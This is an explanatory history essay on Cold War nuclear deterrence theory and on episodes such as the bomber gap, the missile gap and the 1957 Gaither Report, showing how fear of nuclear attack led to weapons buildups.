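# Cold War episodes in which nuclear fear led to buildup instead of restraint

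## Deterrence, first strikes and two kinds of nuclear fear

The Cold War was the rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union, along with their allies, from the late 1940s until the Soviet Union broke up in 1991. For most of that time, each side could have destroyed the other's cities with nuclear weapons. Historians and politicians often credit fear of nuclear war with the agreements that limited these weapons, including the 1963 ban on nuclear tests everywhere except underground and the first ceilings on long-range missiles in 1972. Several times, though, alarm about nuclear attack spread through a government and led it to order more weapons.

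Milne (2017), in *Hope Springs Eternal*, a dissertation that draws on American and Soviet records, found that the urge to build was the more usual response. Two nuclear rivals are mutually vulnerable when neither can count on disarming the other, so that a war would do extraordinary damage to both. They can accept that condition and keep only the forces they need for retaliation, or they can try to escape it with weapons meant to make nuclear war more tolerable. Milne judges that a durable balance was technically possible by the early to mid 1960s, but that neither government ever firmly concluded it would last, and both kept trying to escape their vulnerability. She acknowledges that other scholars disagree. Some hold that both superpowers did accept their vulnerability, and that this made the first serious arms talks possible.

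A buildup here means a new or enlarged weapons programme beyond what a government had already planned. Restraint means a limit on weapons or their use, whether a government agrees it with its rival or adopts it alone.

### Forces that survive and forces that do not

Deterrence is the attempt to prevent an attack by threatening retaliation. Three kinds of force could retaliate. Bombers take hours to arrive and their crews can turn back, but on the ground they are concentrated at a limited number of airfields. An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a land-based missile that can reach the other superpower, arrives in about half an hour, and nobody can reliably recall it. Missile submarines are hard to find at sea, but it may be hard to get orders to them.

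Planners worried most about a first strike, an attack that aims to destroy the other side's nuclear forces before it can use them. A state has a second-strike capability if it can absorb such an attack and still retaliate with devastating force. In the late 1950s many commentators assumed that any state with hydrogen bombs automatically had this capability. Wohlstetter, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, which did research mainly for the US Air Force, wrote *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958) to refute them.

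One of the writers Wohlstetter criticised was the journalist Richard Rovere, who had written that even if the Soviet Union had ten thousand warheads with a missile for each, and the United States had ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers, a Soviet attack would still be folly. Wohlstetter replied that Rovere had assumed that the ten bombs would arrive. Even if the bombers were spread over ten sites, each in a shelter that could withstand anything outside the bomb crater, he calculated that the chance of any one of them surviving an attack on that scale was about one in a million. Surviving the attack was also only one of six requirements for a retaliatory force, which had to operate safely and affordably in peacetime, receive the order to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get past the air defences and destroy targets that the enemy might have sheltered. Each weapon was weak on at least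 one of these. The Polaris submarine, for example, would survive well, but an enemy might jam its communications or destroy the headquarters that gave the order.

Fear therefore depended on the vulnerability of forces as well as their numbers. Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, argued that 200 bombers safe from attack may be worth as much as 2,000 with a ten per cent chance of surviving. A government could not solve the problem simply by buying more exposed bombers. Wohlstetter reckoned that a squadron of heavy bombers with its tankers might cost half a billion dollars over five years, and that a missile costing perhaps sixteen million could destroy it on its base. After allowing for missiles that failed or missed, he put the attacker's advantage at about ten to one. He conceded that figures for weapons still in development were wildly uncertain. How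 alarming the argument was depended on how many missiles the Soviet Union had, and Washington had little evidence about that in 1958.

### Why a vulnerable force invites attack

A force that an enemy can destroy on the ground is dangerous to own because it is most useful if fired first, and the enemy knows this. Schelling, an economist turned strategist, explained the danger with a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both might prefer that the burglar leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to.

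Schelling then asked how much suspicion it takes to cause a war that nobody wants. In his simplest model, peace is worth 1 to each side and a simultaneous attack is worth 0. A successful surprise attack is worth *h* to the attacker and −*h* to the victim, with *h* smaller than 1, so both sides prefer peace. Each side also knows that the other will attack anyway with some probability *P*, out of madness, miscalculation or accident. A side that holds back can expect (1 − *P*) − *Ph*, and a side that attacks can expect (1 − *P*)*h*. Holding back is the better choice only while *P* is less than 1 − *h*. If a successful surprise attack is worth half as much as peace, a government does better to hold back at any risk below one half. If it is worth nine-tenths as much, a risk of just over one in ten makes attacking the rational choice, and the other side, reasoning the same way, attacks as well.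 Protecting the weapons on both sides lowers *h*, which makes a given amount of suspicion less likely to cause a war.

In this model, either one side has sufficient grounds to attack at the outset or both abstain, so fear of the other side's fear does not push the risk steadily upward. Schelling got an upward spiral only when he allowed for nerves or for warning systems that make mistakes. A radar crew that reports bombers quickly is less likely to miss them but will sometimes mistake seagulls for bombers. A government that comes to think an attack more likely will tend to accept more false alarms. This raises the chance that it will attack by mistake, which gives its rival reason to accept more false alarms too.

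Schelling defined a balance as stable only when neither side can strike first and destroy the other's ability to strike back. Equality does not guarantee stability, since two gunfighters with a revolver each are equally armed, but whoever draws first can kill the other before he shoots back.

### Accuracy and warheads

Counterforce means targeting the enemy's weapons instead of its cities. Schelling reasoned that a missile that can destroy other missiles gives its owner a reason to fire first, while one that can only kill civilians does not. By this logic, an undetectable submarine whose missiles are fit only for hitting cities reassures both sides, and he argued that the United States should perhaps not even want to be the only country with one.

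Accuracy does much to determine whether a missile can destroy protected enemy missiles or only cities. The usual measure is circular error probable (CEP), the radius around the target within which half the warheads land. An error of two or three miles matters little against a large city, but destroying a missile under reinforced concrete takes a nearly direct hit. A smaller CEP can therefore make a force fit for a first strike without adding missiles, a change that missile counts don't show.

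The number of missiles also matters, though counterintuitively. Schelling supposed that a country needs 100 missiles to survive an attack in order to retaliate, and that each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying one. To prevent retaliation, an attacker must fire a little over 200 missiles at a force of 200, more than 800 at a force of 400, and more than 2,400 at a force of 800, because each further round only halves what is left. On these assumptions, two large forces are more stable than two small ones, and a side that falls slightly behind has no reason to panic.

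Schelling called this a greatly simplified view. It was based on missiles with one warhead each. A multiple independently targetable reentry vehicle, or MIRV, is one of several warheads on a single missile, each with its own target. With ten warheads apiece, 240 missiles could hit as many targets as 2,400 single-warhead missiles. Such a missile is also a tempting target in its silo, since one accurate hit destroys ten warheads.

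### What an intelligence estimate claims

American officials took much of their picture of Soviet forces from National Intelligence Estimates (NIEs), which the US intelligence agencies began producing in 1950. These were the agencies' agreed written judgements, with dissents in footnotes. The CIA's *Intentions and Capabilities* (1996) explains that "national" meant the agencies had agreed or at least registered an informed dissent, and "estimate" signalled that the contents were somewhat speculative. In the foreword, the CIA's chief historian, who is not a neutral judge of the estimates' importance, writes that they influenced both weapons buying and arms control. She adds that better surveillance from the mid-1960s made it possible to limit the arms race, because the United States was likely to detect each major new Soviet programme.

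The floor space of a missile factory is evidence of how many missiles a rival could build. How many it will build also depends on money, technical problems and what its leaders want, and photographs of a factory reveal little about those. A worst-case estimate describes what the rival could do, rather than what it will probably do. Making such an estimate is not dishonest, but presenting it as the likely case is threat inflation, which means presenting a danger as greater than the available evidence warrants.

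In *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, a chapter in a CIA volume, Garthoff describes why analysts leaned towards the worst case. An underestimate might lead to defeat, while they believed an overestimate would only mean some unnecessary insurance. Nobody clearly asked the politicians responsible to choose between preparing for the most likely threat and preparing for the most serious one. Garthoff writes that from 1946 to 1952, estimates of the Soviet capability to attack usually placed the danger a year and a half to two years ahead, and the predicted date moved later as the years passed.

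In April 1950, CIA analysts expected the Soviet Union to have 200 atomic bombs by mid-1954, but judged that even this stockpile would not necessarily lead Soviet leaders to attack. All the military intelligence offices and the State Department's intelligence bureau dissented, and within two months the CIA gave up that judgement under pressure. The dispute was about Soviet intentions, and the CIA did not need new evidence about Soviet bombs to change its position.

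Garthoff also faults the estimators for treating Soviet plans as fixed. They rarely considered that Moscow might be arming partly in response to Washington. Scholars of international politics call this the security dilemma, in which what one state does for its own safety makes another less safe. The agencies were more discriminating in an estimate that looked ahead to mid-1965, later published by the State Department. They judged that Soviet leaders wanted forces to support their policy, deter the West and fight if war came. They did not think Moscow was building a force that would let it attack and expect only tolerable retaliation.

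### Fear of the rival and fear of shared catastrophe

People in these years had two kinds of nuclear fear. Fear of the rival is the fear that the other side intends to attack or coerce, and will do so once it is strong enough. Fear of shared catastrophe is the fear of a nuclear war that would ruin both sides, no matter who started it or whether anyone intended it.

A government can feel either fear without liking its enemy. In the 1960 essay *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, Schelling (2005) argued that a Soviet gain was not always an American loss, because both countries could lose together. Even governments that completely distrusted each other shared an interest in reducing the advantage of striking first and in avoiding false alarms. Schelling remarked that ancient despots who hated one another had exchanged hostages and drunk from the same glass.

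A hypothetical case shows how the two fears can diverge in response to the same fact. State A keeps 300 missiles in silos. It learns that its rival, state B, has tested a missile with three warheads, each of which has an even chance of destroying a silo. If B builds 200 of these missiles, it will have 600 warheads, two for every silo, and can expect a first strike to leave A with about 75 missiles.

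A's defence minister fears the rival. She points out that B does not need such accuracy to retaliate against cities, and concludes that B wants to be able to strike first or threaten to. She asks for 300 more missiles and a warhead as accurate as B's. The foreign minister accepts all her figures but fears a catastrophe for both countries. He imagines a faulty radar reporting 600 incoming warheads, with A's president having ten minutes to launch the silo missiles or risk losing them. B's generals know that A might launch at such a moment, which gives them a reason to strike first. He wants a treaty against multiple warheads before B finishes its tests, and he opposes giving A the accurate warhead because it would put B's generals in the same position as A's president.

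Both ministers might well vote for submarines, she because B could not destroy them and he because nobody would have to fire them in haste. Fear of shared catastrophe can thus lead to a buildup of a particular kind, so what a government bought matters as well as how much. Schelling's essay likewise held that arms control might mean more weapons, fewer weapons or different ones, and that a reconnaissance satellite might look like a warning device one year and a targeting aid the next.

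One person can also hold both fears. Wohlstetter wrote to warn of a Soviet surprise attack, and he listed Soviet fear of an American one among the circumstances that might make such an attack sensible for Moscow. Readers could adopt whichever fear they preferred. The editors of Air & Space Forces Magazine spoke for an association of air force supporters. *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, their preface to his article, concluded that deterrent strength had to be "overwhelming", although Wohlstetter himself had complained that Americans confused deterrence with matching or exceeding the enemy's weapons.

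### Four questions and seven cases

Only the historical record can show whether the difference between the two fears explains why some alarms ended in weapons and others in limits. Four questions make the episodes comparable: what people feared, what was true as far as later evidence can establish, what governments built, and whether they limited anything. The third question needs particular care. Weapons take years to develop, and officials may use a scare to justify a programme they already wanted, so a missile that followed an alarm did not necessarily result from it.

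The cases, in order of their starting dates, are these:

- 1955–1961: the bomber gap and the missile gap, two supposed Soviet leads in long-range weapons.
- November 1957: the Gaither Report, a secret study of American defences for President Eisenhower.
- October 1962: the Cuban Missile Crisis, the confrontation over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and the Soviet buildup that followed.
- 1976: Team B, a panel of outside experts who wrote a competing estimate of Soviet aims.
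- 1976–1983: the window of vulnerability, a period in which American ICBMs would supposedly lie open to a first strike.
- 1979–1983: the Euromissiles, the Soviet and American missiles for use within Europe, and the war scare of 1983.
- From March 1983: the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's programme for a shield against missiles.

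## The bomber gap and the missile gap, 1955–1961

American intelligence agencies had few ways to count Soviet bombers in the mid-1950s. Soviet secrecy kept agents away from air bases and factories, so analysts relied heavily on parades, where the Soviet government decided what foreigners would see. At the 1955 Aviation Day display, formations of a new four-engine jet bomber, which Western analysts called the Bison, flew past the reviewing stand. Its capabilities seemed close to those of the B-52, the newest American heavy bomber. According to the CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, a historical introduction to the declassified estimates, the same ten aircraft apparently flew past more than once. They were probably all the Bisons the Soviet Union had, but observers concluded that at least 20 were operational. Since part of any air force is always under repair, 20 in the air implied as many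 as 40 in all.

In 1954 the agencies expected the Soviet Union to have about 100 jet heavy bombers by mid-1959. In March 1956 they raised that estimate to 400 Bisons and also expected 300 Bears, a heavy bomber with turboprop engines. They calculated that about 640 bombers of all types could by then reach their target areas in an opening attack on the United States.

The agencies admitted in the same document that their evidence was incomplete and in places fragmentary. To fill the gaps, they reasoned that Soviet leaders would insist on being able to attack American nuclear forces, would have to rely mainly on aircraft until 1959, and so would build a great many long-range bombers. The agencies also warned that Moscow might concentrate on missiles instead, and it did. Garthoff reports that the Soviet Union never fielded more than 150 heavy bombers, plus 50 fitted out as tankers, against projections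 of 700 to 800. Soviet leaders apparently never considered the Bison satisfactory, and their factories built fewer than 100.

In the spring of 1956, when the projections were highest, the Eisenhower administration raised planned B-52 production from 17 aircraft a month to 20. Congress thought this too little and voted about $900 million more for the Air Force than the president had requested. The Air Force eventually bought almost 750 B-52s, but it had started the programme before anyone in the West saw a Bison, so the scare accounts for only part of that fleet.

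### What the U-2 photographs did

The CIA first sent the U-2, a high-altitude spy plane, over the Soviet Union on 4 July 1956. Popular accounts disagree about its part in the bomber gap. In one version, it added to the scare because a pilot photographed 30 Bisons on a single airfield and analysts, not realising that this was the whole fleet, multiplied the 30 by the number of Soviet bomber bases.

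The dates are evidence against this version, because the agencies issued their projection of 700 heavy bombers four months before the first U-2 flight over the Soviet Union. According to the CIA's declassified history of the U-2 (CIA, 1992), the July flights photographed nine long-range bomber bases and found no Bisons at any of them. The Air Force had claimed that the Soviet Union had almost 100. Because of the photographs, the White House turned down Air Force requests for more B-52s to "catch up".

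The photographs did not settle the matter at once. They showed no Bisons at nine bases, but the agencies believed that Soviet long-range bombers had about 25 home bases, which left room for doubt. Eisenhower also stopped the flights on 10 July after a Soviet protest, remarking later that if another country flew over the United States in this way, "the reaction would be drastic". The CIA's 1957 memorandum *Desirability of Interim Revision of Estimate on Soviet Heavy Bomber Strength* noted inconclusive signs that Bison production was at last increasing.

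Estimates of Soviet bomber production fell after the U-2 flights. The *Memorandum From John Eisenhower to Goodpaster*, written by the president's son, who worked on the White House staff, traces the decline. By 1957 the agencies had found that production of both bombers was below their 1956 forecast, and in 1958 they judged that the Soviet Union had probably given up a rapid buildup with its existing models. The CIA's histories support the view that U-2 evidence refuted the bomber gap, though the estimates took about two years to come close to the truth.

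In November 1956, the CIA gave Congress lower figures for Bison production but could not explain the change without revealing the U-2. Some members suspected that the Air Force had inflated the earlier figures to get more funding, or that the White House had ordered the new ones reduced to save money. Senators had much the same suspicions about missile estimates three years later.

### Sputnik and the Soviet missile claims

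In August 1957 the Soviet news agency TASS announced a successful test of an ICBM. On 4 October the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, and within weeks it launched a second. Both satellites went up on versions of the new missile, which American analysts called the SS-6, and a rocket that can put a satellite into orbit can also carry a warhead to another continent. The Gaither Report that November deepened the alarm inside the US government.

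Until then the American estimates of Soviet ICBMs had been fairly good. Between October 1954 and March 1957, Garthoff notes, the agencies expected the first operational missiles in 1960 or 1961, close to what happened. In December 1957, in what he calls a "somewhat panicked reaction", they moved to an earlier date. The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970), a file of internal papers, shows that the agencies now expected the first operational missiles between mid-1958 and mid-1959, and thought that the Soviet Union could have 500 between mid-1960 and mid-1961. The test and the satellites were good evidence that Soviet engineers could build a powerful rocket, but little evidence of how many rockets Soviet leaders meant to buy.

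Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged the alarming interpretation. In February 1959 he announced that his country had organised the mass production of ICBMs, and he bragged that its factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* quotes his explanation to his son that the number of missiles mattered less than whether Americans believed in Soviet power. The bluff convinced some CIA analysts. *Closing the Missile Gap*, a CIA history by Parkinson and Potter, records that Edward Proctor and Roland Inlow, two of the agency's leading missile analysts, accepted mass production as a fact in a June 1959 paper.

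### The estimate of February 1960

In August 1959 the CIA asked a panel of missile experts under Laurence Hyland, of Hughes Aircraft, to review the evidence on Soviet ICBMs. When the panel had last met, in November 1958, it expected 20 to 30 more Soviet ICBM tests by the following July. It now learned there had been only 15. It concluded that the Soviet programme was moving at a deliberate pace and that Moscow could deploy only about ten ICBMs in the short term. The panel still thought Moscow might have 400 to 500 by late 1962.

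The agencies adopted the idea of a deliberate pace in NIE 11-8-59, which they approved in February 1960. For the first time they made launchers the main measure of the force, because a missile that has nothing to fire it is no immediate threat. The low end of their range assumed that one factory was making ICBMs, and the high end assumed two. Parkinson and Potter compare the projections with the numbers that analysts established later in the 1960s:

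| Date | Actual launchers | Intelligence community's projection | Air Force figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1960 | – | 10 | 10 |
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

The Air Force's estimates of Soviet missile numbers up to mid-1961 lay within the range that the other agencies accepted, although it later gained a reputation for inventing the missile gap. Even the low end of that range, which the Army and Navy preferred, was 35 times the true number for mid-1961. For later years, the Air Force overestimated by more than the other agencies did. Its figure for mid-1963 was seven times too high, while the general projection was four to five times too high.

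### Why tests looked like deployment

American analysts overestimated the Soviet missile force mainly because they misjudged the SS-6. Soviet crews kept testing it, and the analysts saw no sign of a replacement. They reasoned that a government would not keep testing a missile it did not plan to deploy, so they expected the Soviets to deploy the SS-6 in large numbers. Parkinson and Potter point out that the continued testing was the strongest evidence the analysts had.

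They did not know that Soviet leaders had decided, apparently in 1958, to deploy only a handful of SS-6s and wait for a better missile. The SS-6 weighed about 500,000 pounds, and each site needed an enormous amount of supporting equipment. Crews could not keep the missile ready to fire because its super-cooled propellant could not stay in it for long. It was an excellent space rocket, and the Soviet Union continued to use it as one.

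Soviet crews fired no ICBMs for a long period in 1958 and 1959, and this gap in testing was just as hard to interpret. According to Garthoff, analysts in the CIA, Army and Navy thought the engineers had run into problems, while the Air Force thought the engineers had solved their problems and moved on to deployment. The test record alone could not show which view was right.

Launch sites would have been better evidence, but nobody could find any outside the test range. Inlow calculated that a force of 500 missiles might require up to half a million construction workers, who should have been hard to hide. The Air Force had kept a long list of suspected sites largely to itself, and the Air Force colonel who chaired the agencies' missile committee in effect had to summon his own service to produce it. By April 1960 a working group had reviewed about 95 locations. It confirmed the test range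 and rated four other places as possible, one of which, Plesetsk, later proved to be a missile base.

U-2 pilots had not photographed large parts of the Soviet Union, so the estimators did not treat the lack of evidence of deployment as evidence that there was none. This was logically defensible, but it meant that no observation could have lowered their numbers. Sherman Kent, who chaired the board that drafted the estimates, acknowledged the problem in a briefing note of February 1961. He wrote that the evidence on production and deployment was so poor that his staff would have preferred to give no figures, but they gave them because the ICBM was too important a threat to leave out.

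As the CIA's *What was the Missile Gap?* explains, politicians and journalists then compared the number of missiles that analysts thought the Soviet Union could have with the number that Washington had already planned. The estimates could not support this comparison, because the Soviet figure was a guess at how fast the country could build, while the American figure was a budget decision that Washington could change. The United States was never behind in deployed missiles. Its first operational ICBM, an Atlas, was ready in September 1959, and the Arms Control Association dates the first Soviet one to January 1960.

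### From "could" to "will probably"

In 1959 the secretary of defence, Neil McElroy, testified that the Soviet Union could soon have three times as many ICBMs as the United States. In January 1960 his successor, Thomas Gates, told Congress that there was no missile gap. He said earlier figures were based on what the Soviet Union could theoretically build, and the new estimate was the first based on what it would probably build.

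The new measure allowed a better comparison with American plans, but it came at a convenient moment for an administration that wanted to hold down military spending. Senator Lyndon Johnson opened a joint committee hearing on 29 January by announcing that members would ask Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA, why the measure had changed. Dulles replied repeatedly that his analysts had more evidence as well as a new method. He said that 15 of the 21 successful Soviet long-range firings had taken place in 1959, and that the programme appeared orderly. The committees' lawyer cross-examined him for the rest of the afternoon.

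The senators had grounds for suspicion, since the administration had changed its method and its conclusion at the same time and asked them to trust evidence they could not examine. The objection was not purely partisan, as Roger Hilsman, the head of the State Department's intelligence bureau, argued in a June 1961 dissent that an estimate should still include the largest force the Soviet Union could have. The senators feared that the new figures were too low, but even the lowest was many times too high. Estimating what the Soviet Union would probably do had not helped much, because analysts still assumed it would want large numbers of SS-6 missiles.

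### The Air Force's dissent and the British estimates

Major General James Walsh, the head of Air Force intelligence, agreed with the other agencies that the Soviet Union was not running a crash programme, but he disagreed about the programme's purpose. The other agencies believed that Soviet leaders probably wanted enough ICBMs to deter the United States and, if war seemed imminent, to strike first. Walsh believed that the Soviet leaders would settle for nothing less than decisive military superiority.

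This belief affected the numbers. A government that wants superiority has a reason to keep building after it has enough missiles for a deterrent, so the Air Force's figures diverged from the others after 1961. In a companion estimate, most of the agencies argued that cost and uncertainty would keep Moscow from building a force that could win a general war with acceptable losses. Inlow told Dulles in February 1960 that the figures were controversial mainly because the agencies disagreed about the Soviet goal. Photographs might have limited the argument, but without them each agency's forecast depended on its view of Soviet aims, and Walsh's dissent reflected his fear of those aims.

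By August 1960 the agencies disagreed so widely that their estimate could only set out three possible Soviet programmes. Dulles favoured one that would reach 400 ICBMs by mid-1963. The Air Force chose 700, and the Army and Navy chose 200. The estimate contained 36 dissenting footnotes. Parkinson and Potter observe that these supported the short-term interests of the individual services. This applies to the low figures too, because the Army and Navy competed with the Air Force for money. Air Force estimators kept their view even as the evidence turned against it. In June 1961 they forecast 1,450 Soviet launchers by mid-1966. According to Garthoff, the actual force levelled off at 209 between 1963 and 1965 and did not reach 1,450 until 1971.

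British intelligence estimated Soviet ICBMs more accurately than American intelligence did, despite working from very similar, and possibly some identical, raw material. The difference came largely from the assumptions that analysts in each country brought to thin evidence. But for most of the period the British did poorly on Soviet medium- and intermediate-range missiles, which could reach Britain, so they were not better at estimating missiles in general.

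### How the gap closed

The search for launch sites had not yet produced an answer when Soviet forces shot down a U-2 flown by Francis Gary Powers on 1 May 1960. Powers was on his way to photograph several suspected missile complexes, including Plesetsk. If he had completed the flight, he would probably have found launch sites and might have revealed a new Soviet missile. His capture ended U-2 flights over the Soviet Union. In October 1960 Proctor, who was now running a CIA task force on the problem, reported that he could not yet foresee a breakthrough.

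In August 1960 Corona, a secret American satellite programme, returned its first usable photographs of the Soviet Union. They were less sharp than those from the U-2 but covered far more ground. A flight in December took the first satellite pictures of an ICBM site, and image quality improved considerably by the summer of 1961.

Two other sources helped to explain the satellite images. On 24 October 1960 a missile exploded during a launch at the Soviet test range and killed Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, the commander of the Soviet missile forces. Moscow Radio blamed an air crash. Over the next few months American analysts worked out that the missile was a new type, the SS-7, which was smaller and used fuel that could be stored. This made it easier to believe that Moscow had passed over the SS-6. Then, in the spring of 1961, Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet military intelligence officer spying for the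 CIA and the British, told his handlers that the missile gap was a hoax. He said Khrushchev wanted to give the impression of a huge ICBM programme when he had practically none. Penkovsky also warned that the Soviet Union would eventually have many missiles.

In June 1961 the intelligence agencies still put the current Soviet force at 50 to 100 launchers, although the Army and Navy said "a few". Analysts identified two ICBM complexes in satellite photographs taken that summer, and in early September the Hyland panel concluded that the Soviet Union had no more than 25 operational launching pads, too few for a first strike. On 21 September the agencies lowered their estimate to 10 to 25 launchers, which was still too high, and predicted no marked increase in the coming months. Four days later the columnist Joseph Alsop, who had done much to publicise the gap, published the gist of the new estimate.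 In October Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defence, described the American lead in a speech.

### What the United States built, and how much of it was prudent

After Sputnik, Eisenhower's administration enlarged the planned force of Atlas and Titan ICBMs and brought forward the first Polaris submarines. It also arranged to base shorter-range missiles in Britain, Italy and Turkey, and put about a third of its bombers on alert, ready to take off at short notice. In March 1961 President Kennedy asked Congress to raise the planned Polaris fleet from 19 submarines to 29, to double the capacity for producing Minuteman, a new solid-fuelled ICBM, and to put half the bombers on alert. The alarm enlarged and sped up the Atlas and Polaris programmes, which had both begun before Sputnik.

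Kennedy's request came a month after his secretary of defence, Robert McNamara, told reporters that he could find no missile gap. McNamara defended the buildup in a 1967 speech, which the military history website Weapons and Warfare quotes in part. He said that in 1961 the Soviet Union had few ICBMs but had the technology and factories to build many more. American officials did not know whether it would, so the United States built Minuteman and Polaris as insurance. McNamara did not think this unjustified, but he conceded that with better information the United States would not have needed so large an arsenal.

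The case for insurance was strongest where American forces were exposed. The estimators worried most that Soviet missiles might hit the bombers on their airfields in 1961, before the United States had enough protected missiles of its own. In August 1960 the agencies thought the Soviet Union might be able to damage the bomber bases heavily by the middle of 1961 on the Air Force's figures, or by late 1961 on Dulles's. The four launchers it actually had were too few for such an attack, but the airfields would become vulnerable once it deployed enough missiles. The Arms Control Association, whose article warns against inflated threats, accepts that part of the American response was necessary and overdue. Keeping bombers on alert and putting missiles in submarines made a surprise attack less attractive at any plausible number of Soviet missiles.

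Uncertainty is a weaker argument for matching or exceeding a large Soviet ICBM force that analysts had only inferred. Missiles take years to build, which is a reason to order them early, but orders can be cut when the evidence changes. By late September 1961, the U.S. government knew that the Soviet Union had at most a couple of dozen ICBMs ready to fire, and most of the new American missiles were not yet in place. The Kennedy administration nevertheless later chose a force of 1,000 Minutemen.

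## The Gaither Report of November 1957

In April 1957 the National Security Council, the president's committee for foreign and military policy, ordered several studies of whether the federal government should build shelters for civilians. It gave one to a panel of scientists, businessmen and retired officers under H. Rowan Gaither of the Ford Foundation. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the panel records that Gaither fell ill in September and that Robert Sprague, the head of an electrical company, replaced him as director. More than ninety people took part, among them Paul Nitze, who warned of a similar period of danger in the 1970s. They began work in May, before the first Sputnik, and delivered their report on 7 November, about five weeks after its launch.

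### From shelters to bombers

The council had asked the panel to compare two ways of protecting civilians from nuclear attack: active defences, which shoot down the attacker, and passive defences, such as shelters, which reduce the harm from what gets through. The panel's secondary task was to consider how well American retaliatory forces deterred an attack. The panel put this secondary task first in its report, which Congress's Joint Committee on Defense Production later printed as *Deterrence and Survival in the Nuclear Age* (1976).

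The panel found that air defences would give little protection if Soviet bombers flew low or jammed the radar, and that existing civil defence plans would give no significant protection. Civilians therefore depended on the Strategic Air Command (SAC), the Air Force's long-range bomber force, to deter an attack. If Soviet forces could destroy SAC on the ground, American cities would lose their only protection. The panel concluded that the best way to protect civilians was to protect and enlarge the striking force, and it ranked shelters and air defences somewhat lower.

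This reasoning supports protecting the bombers. To justify a larger force, the panel also had to judge what Soviet leaders wanted and what weapons they would soon have.

The Gaither Report dealt with Soviet aims in one sentence and devoted the rest to capabilities. The panel had found no evidence since 1945 "to refute the conclusion that USSR intentions are expansionist", and it thought Soviet military efforts went beyond any idea of defence. The panel assumed that Soviet aims were hostile and asked whether anything disproved this, which is a much easier test to pass than asking what the evidence showed.

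The panel estimated that the Soviet economy was a little over a third the size of the American one and growing one and a half times as fast. Combined Soviet spending on the armed forces and heavy industry, about $57 billion a year, already equalled American spending. The panel projected that if Soviet military spending kept growing as it had in the 1950s and American military spending stayed constant, the Soviet figure might be double the American one within a decade. Both conditions are doubtful, since the first assumes that a few years' growth would continue for another ten and the second assumes that the United States would not react.

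The panel also noticed that Soviet factories had recently built few long-range jet bombers, a fact that had begun to weaken belief in a bomber gap. The panel inferred that Moscow was accepting a temporary risk while it moved much of its effort to missiles, so the low bomber production now supported the fear of missiles.

### Catching the bombers on the ground

The panel decided early to use existing studies. RAND had been examining the vulnerability of bomber bases since 1951, and Wohlstetter had helped write an earlier stage of the work. RAND analyst Edward Oliver was the panel's technical adviser. RAND's *Protecting U.S. Power to Strike Back in the 1950's and 1960's* (1956) explains the danger in more detail than the panel did.

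In one of RAND's map exercises, about 500 Soviet heavy bombers carrying one-megaton bombs attack SAC's bases in 1961. Radar in the far north detects them, and they take more than four hours on average to reach their targets. American defences shoot down all but about 120, but only 12 per cent of SAC's aircraft take off ready to fight, because it takes many hours to assemble crews and prepare most of the bombers. Most of the force survives, and most of the surviving aircraft take off with bombs loaded. But they all need fuel, some need repairs, and a second Soviet wave could catch them when they land. If SAC kept a third of its aircraft on alert, slightly more than a third would leave ready to fight. RAND considered this attack scenario favourable to the United States, since Soviet bombers could fly around the radar line and approach from the south.

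RAND claimed that it assumed the Soviet Union was no stronger than intelligence estimates indicated, and usually weaker. Those estimates were far too high in 1956, but SAC was vulnerable to smaller attacks too. It had only about 30 bases in the United States, one bomb could destroy many parked aircraft, and RAND's exercises included raids by as few as 56 bombers.

RAND recommended about fifty measures to improve warning, speed up SAC's response and shelter its aircraft. Together they would cost about 5 per cent of planned spending on SAC and its defence. RAND took no position on how many bombers the United States needed, and it treated matching the Russians "plane for plane" as irrelevant to deterrence, as Wohlstetter did again in 1958.

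### The panel's programme

The Gaither panel recommended the same kinds of protection. It wanted perhaps 500 SAC aircraft to be able to take off within the warning time of a bomber attack, and later a force that could react to missiles in 7 to 22 minutes. It also wanted SAC to spread its aircraft over more airfields, put many of them in blast-resistant shelters and defend its bases with anti-aircraft missiles.

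The panel then went further than RAND and proposed a much larger offensive force, which it described as a way to match the ICBMs that Russia was expected to have early:

- 600 ICBMs by mid-1963, where the existing plan was for an initial force of 80.
- 240 intermediate-range missiles, to be based overseas, instead of 60.
- About three times the six Polaris submarines planned for 1965, with the first ready at least a year earlier than planned.

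More missiles could also help deterrence without matching another country's arsenal. The panel wanted all ICBM bases after the first few Atlas sites hardened to withstand nearby explosions, and submarines were safer still. But the immediate problem in 1959 was that the bombers could not take off in time, and the 600 ICBMs due in 1963 would not solve it.

The panel proposed protecting civilians directly with fallout shelters for the whole country, better air defences and missile defences for cities. Fallout shelters protect people from radiation but not from blast. The panel estimated that in one medium-sized attack about half the unprotected population would be casualties, and that shelters would prevent nearly half of those casualties. It also thought shelters would deter an attack, because they would convince Soviet leaders that the United States was ready to retaliate.

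The measures for the striking force would cost $19.1 billion over fiscal years 1959 to 1963, and those for civilians $25.1 billion. The total of $44.2 billion would come on top of a defence budget of $38 billion a year. In 1961, the most expensive year, the programme would raise defence spending by almost a third. The panel thought existing taxes could just about pay for the striking force measures, but that the whole programme would require higher taxes and more federal debt.

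### The four-period timetable

An appendix divided the future into four periods, on the assumption that the United States kept to its existing plans:

| Period | What the panel expected |
|---|---|
| A: late 1957 to 1959 or early 1960 | Either side could almost disarm the other with a surprise attack on its bombers. The United States could fix its own weakness by putting SAC on alert. |
| B: to 1961 or 1962 | The Soviet Union would have a significant ICBM force and the United States would not. SAC might be completely vulnerable. |
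| C: to between 1970 and 1975 | Both sides would have many more ICBMs and some defences against them. An attack could still be decisive against a country without fallout shelters. |
| D: after that | An attack by either side might kill nearly everyone in the other's cities, even in blast shelters. |

Periods A and B explain the panel's urgency. The panel called the next two years critical and wrote that failing to act at once would be an unacceptable risk. It also remarked that once SAC was on alert, the United States might never again be in such a strong position to negotiate.

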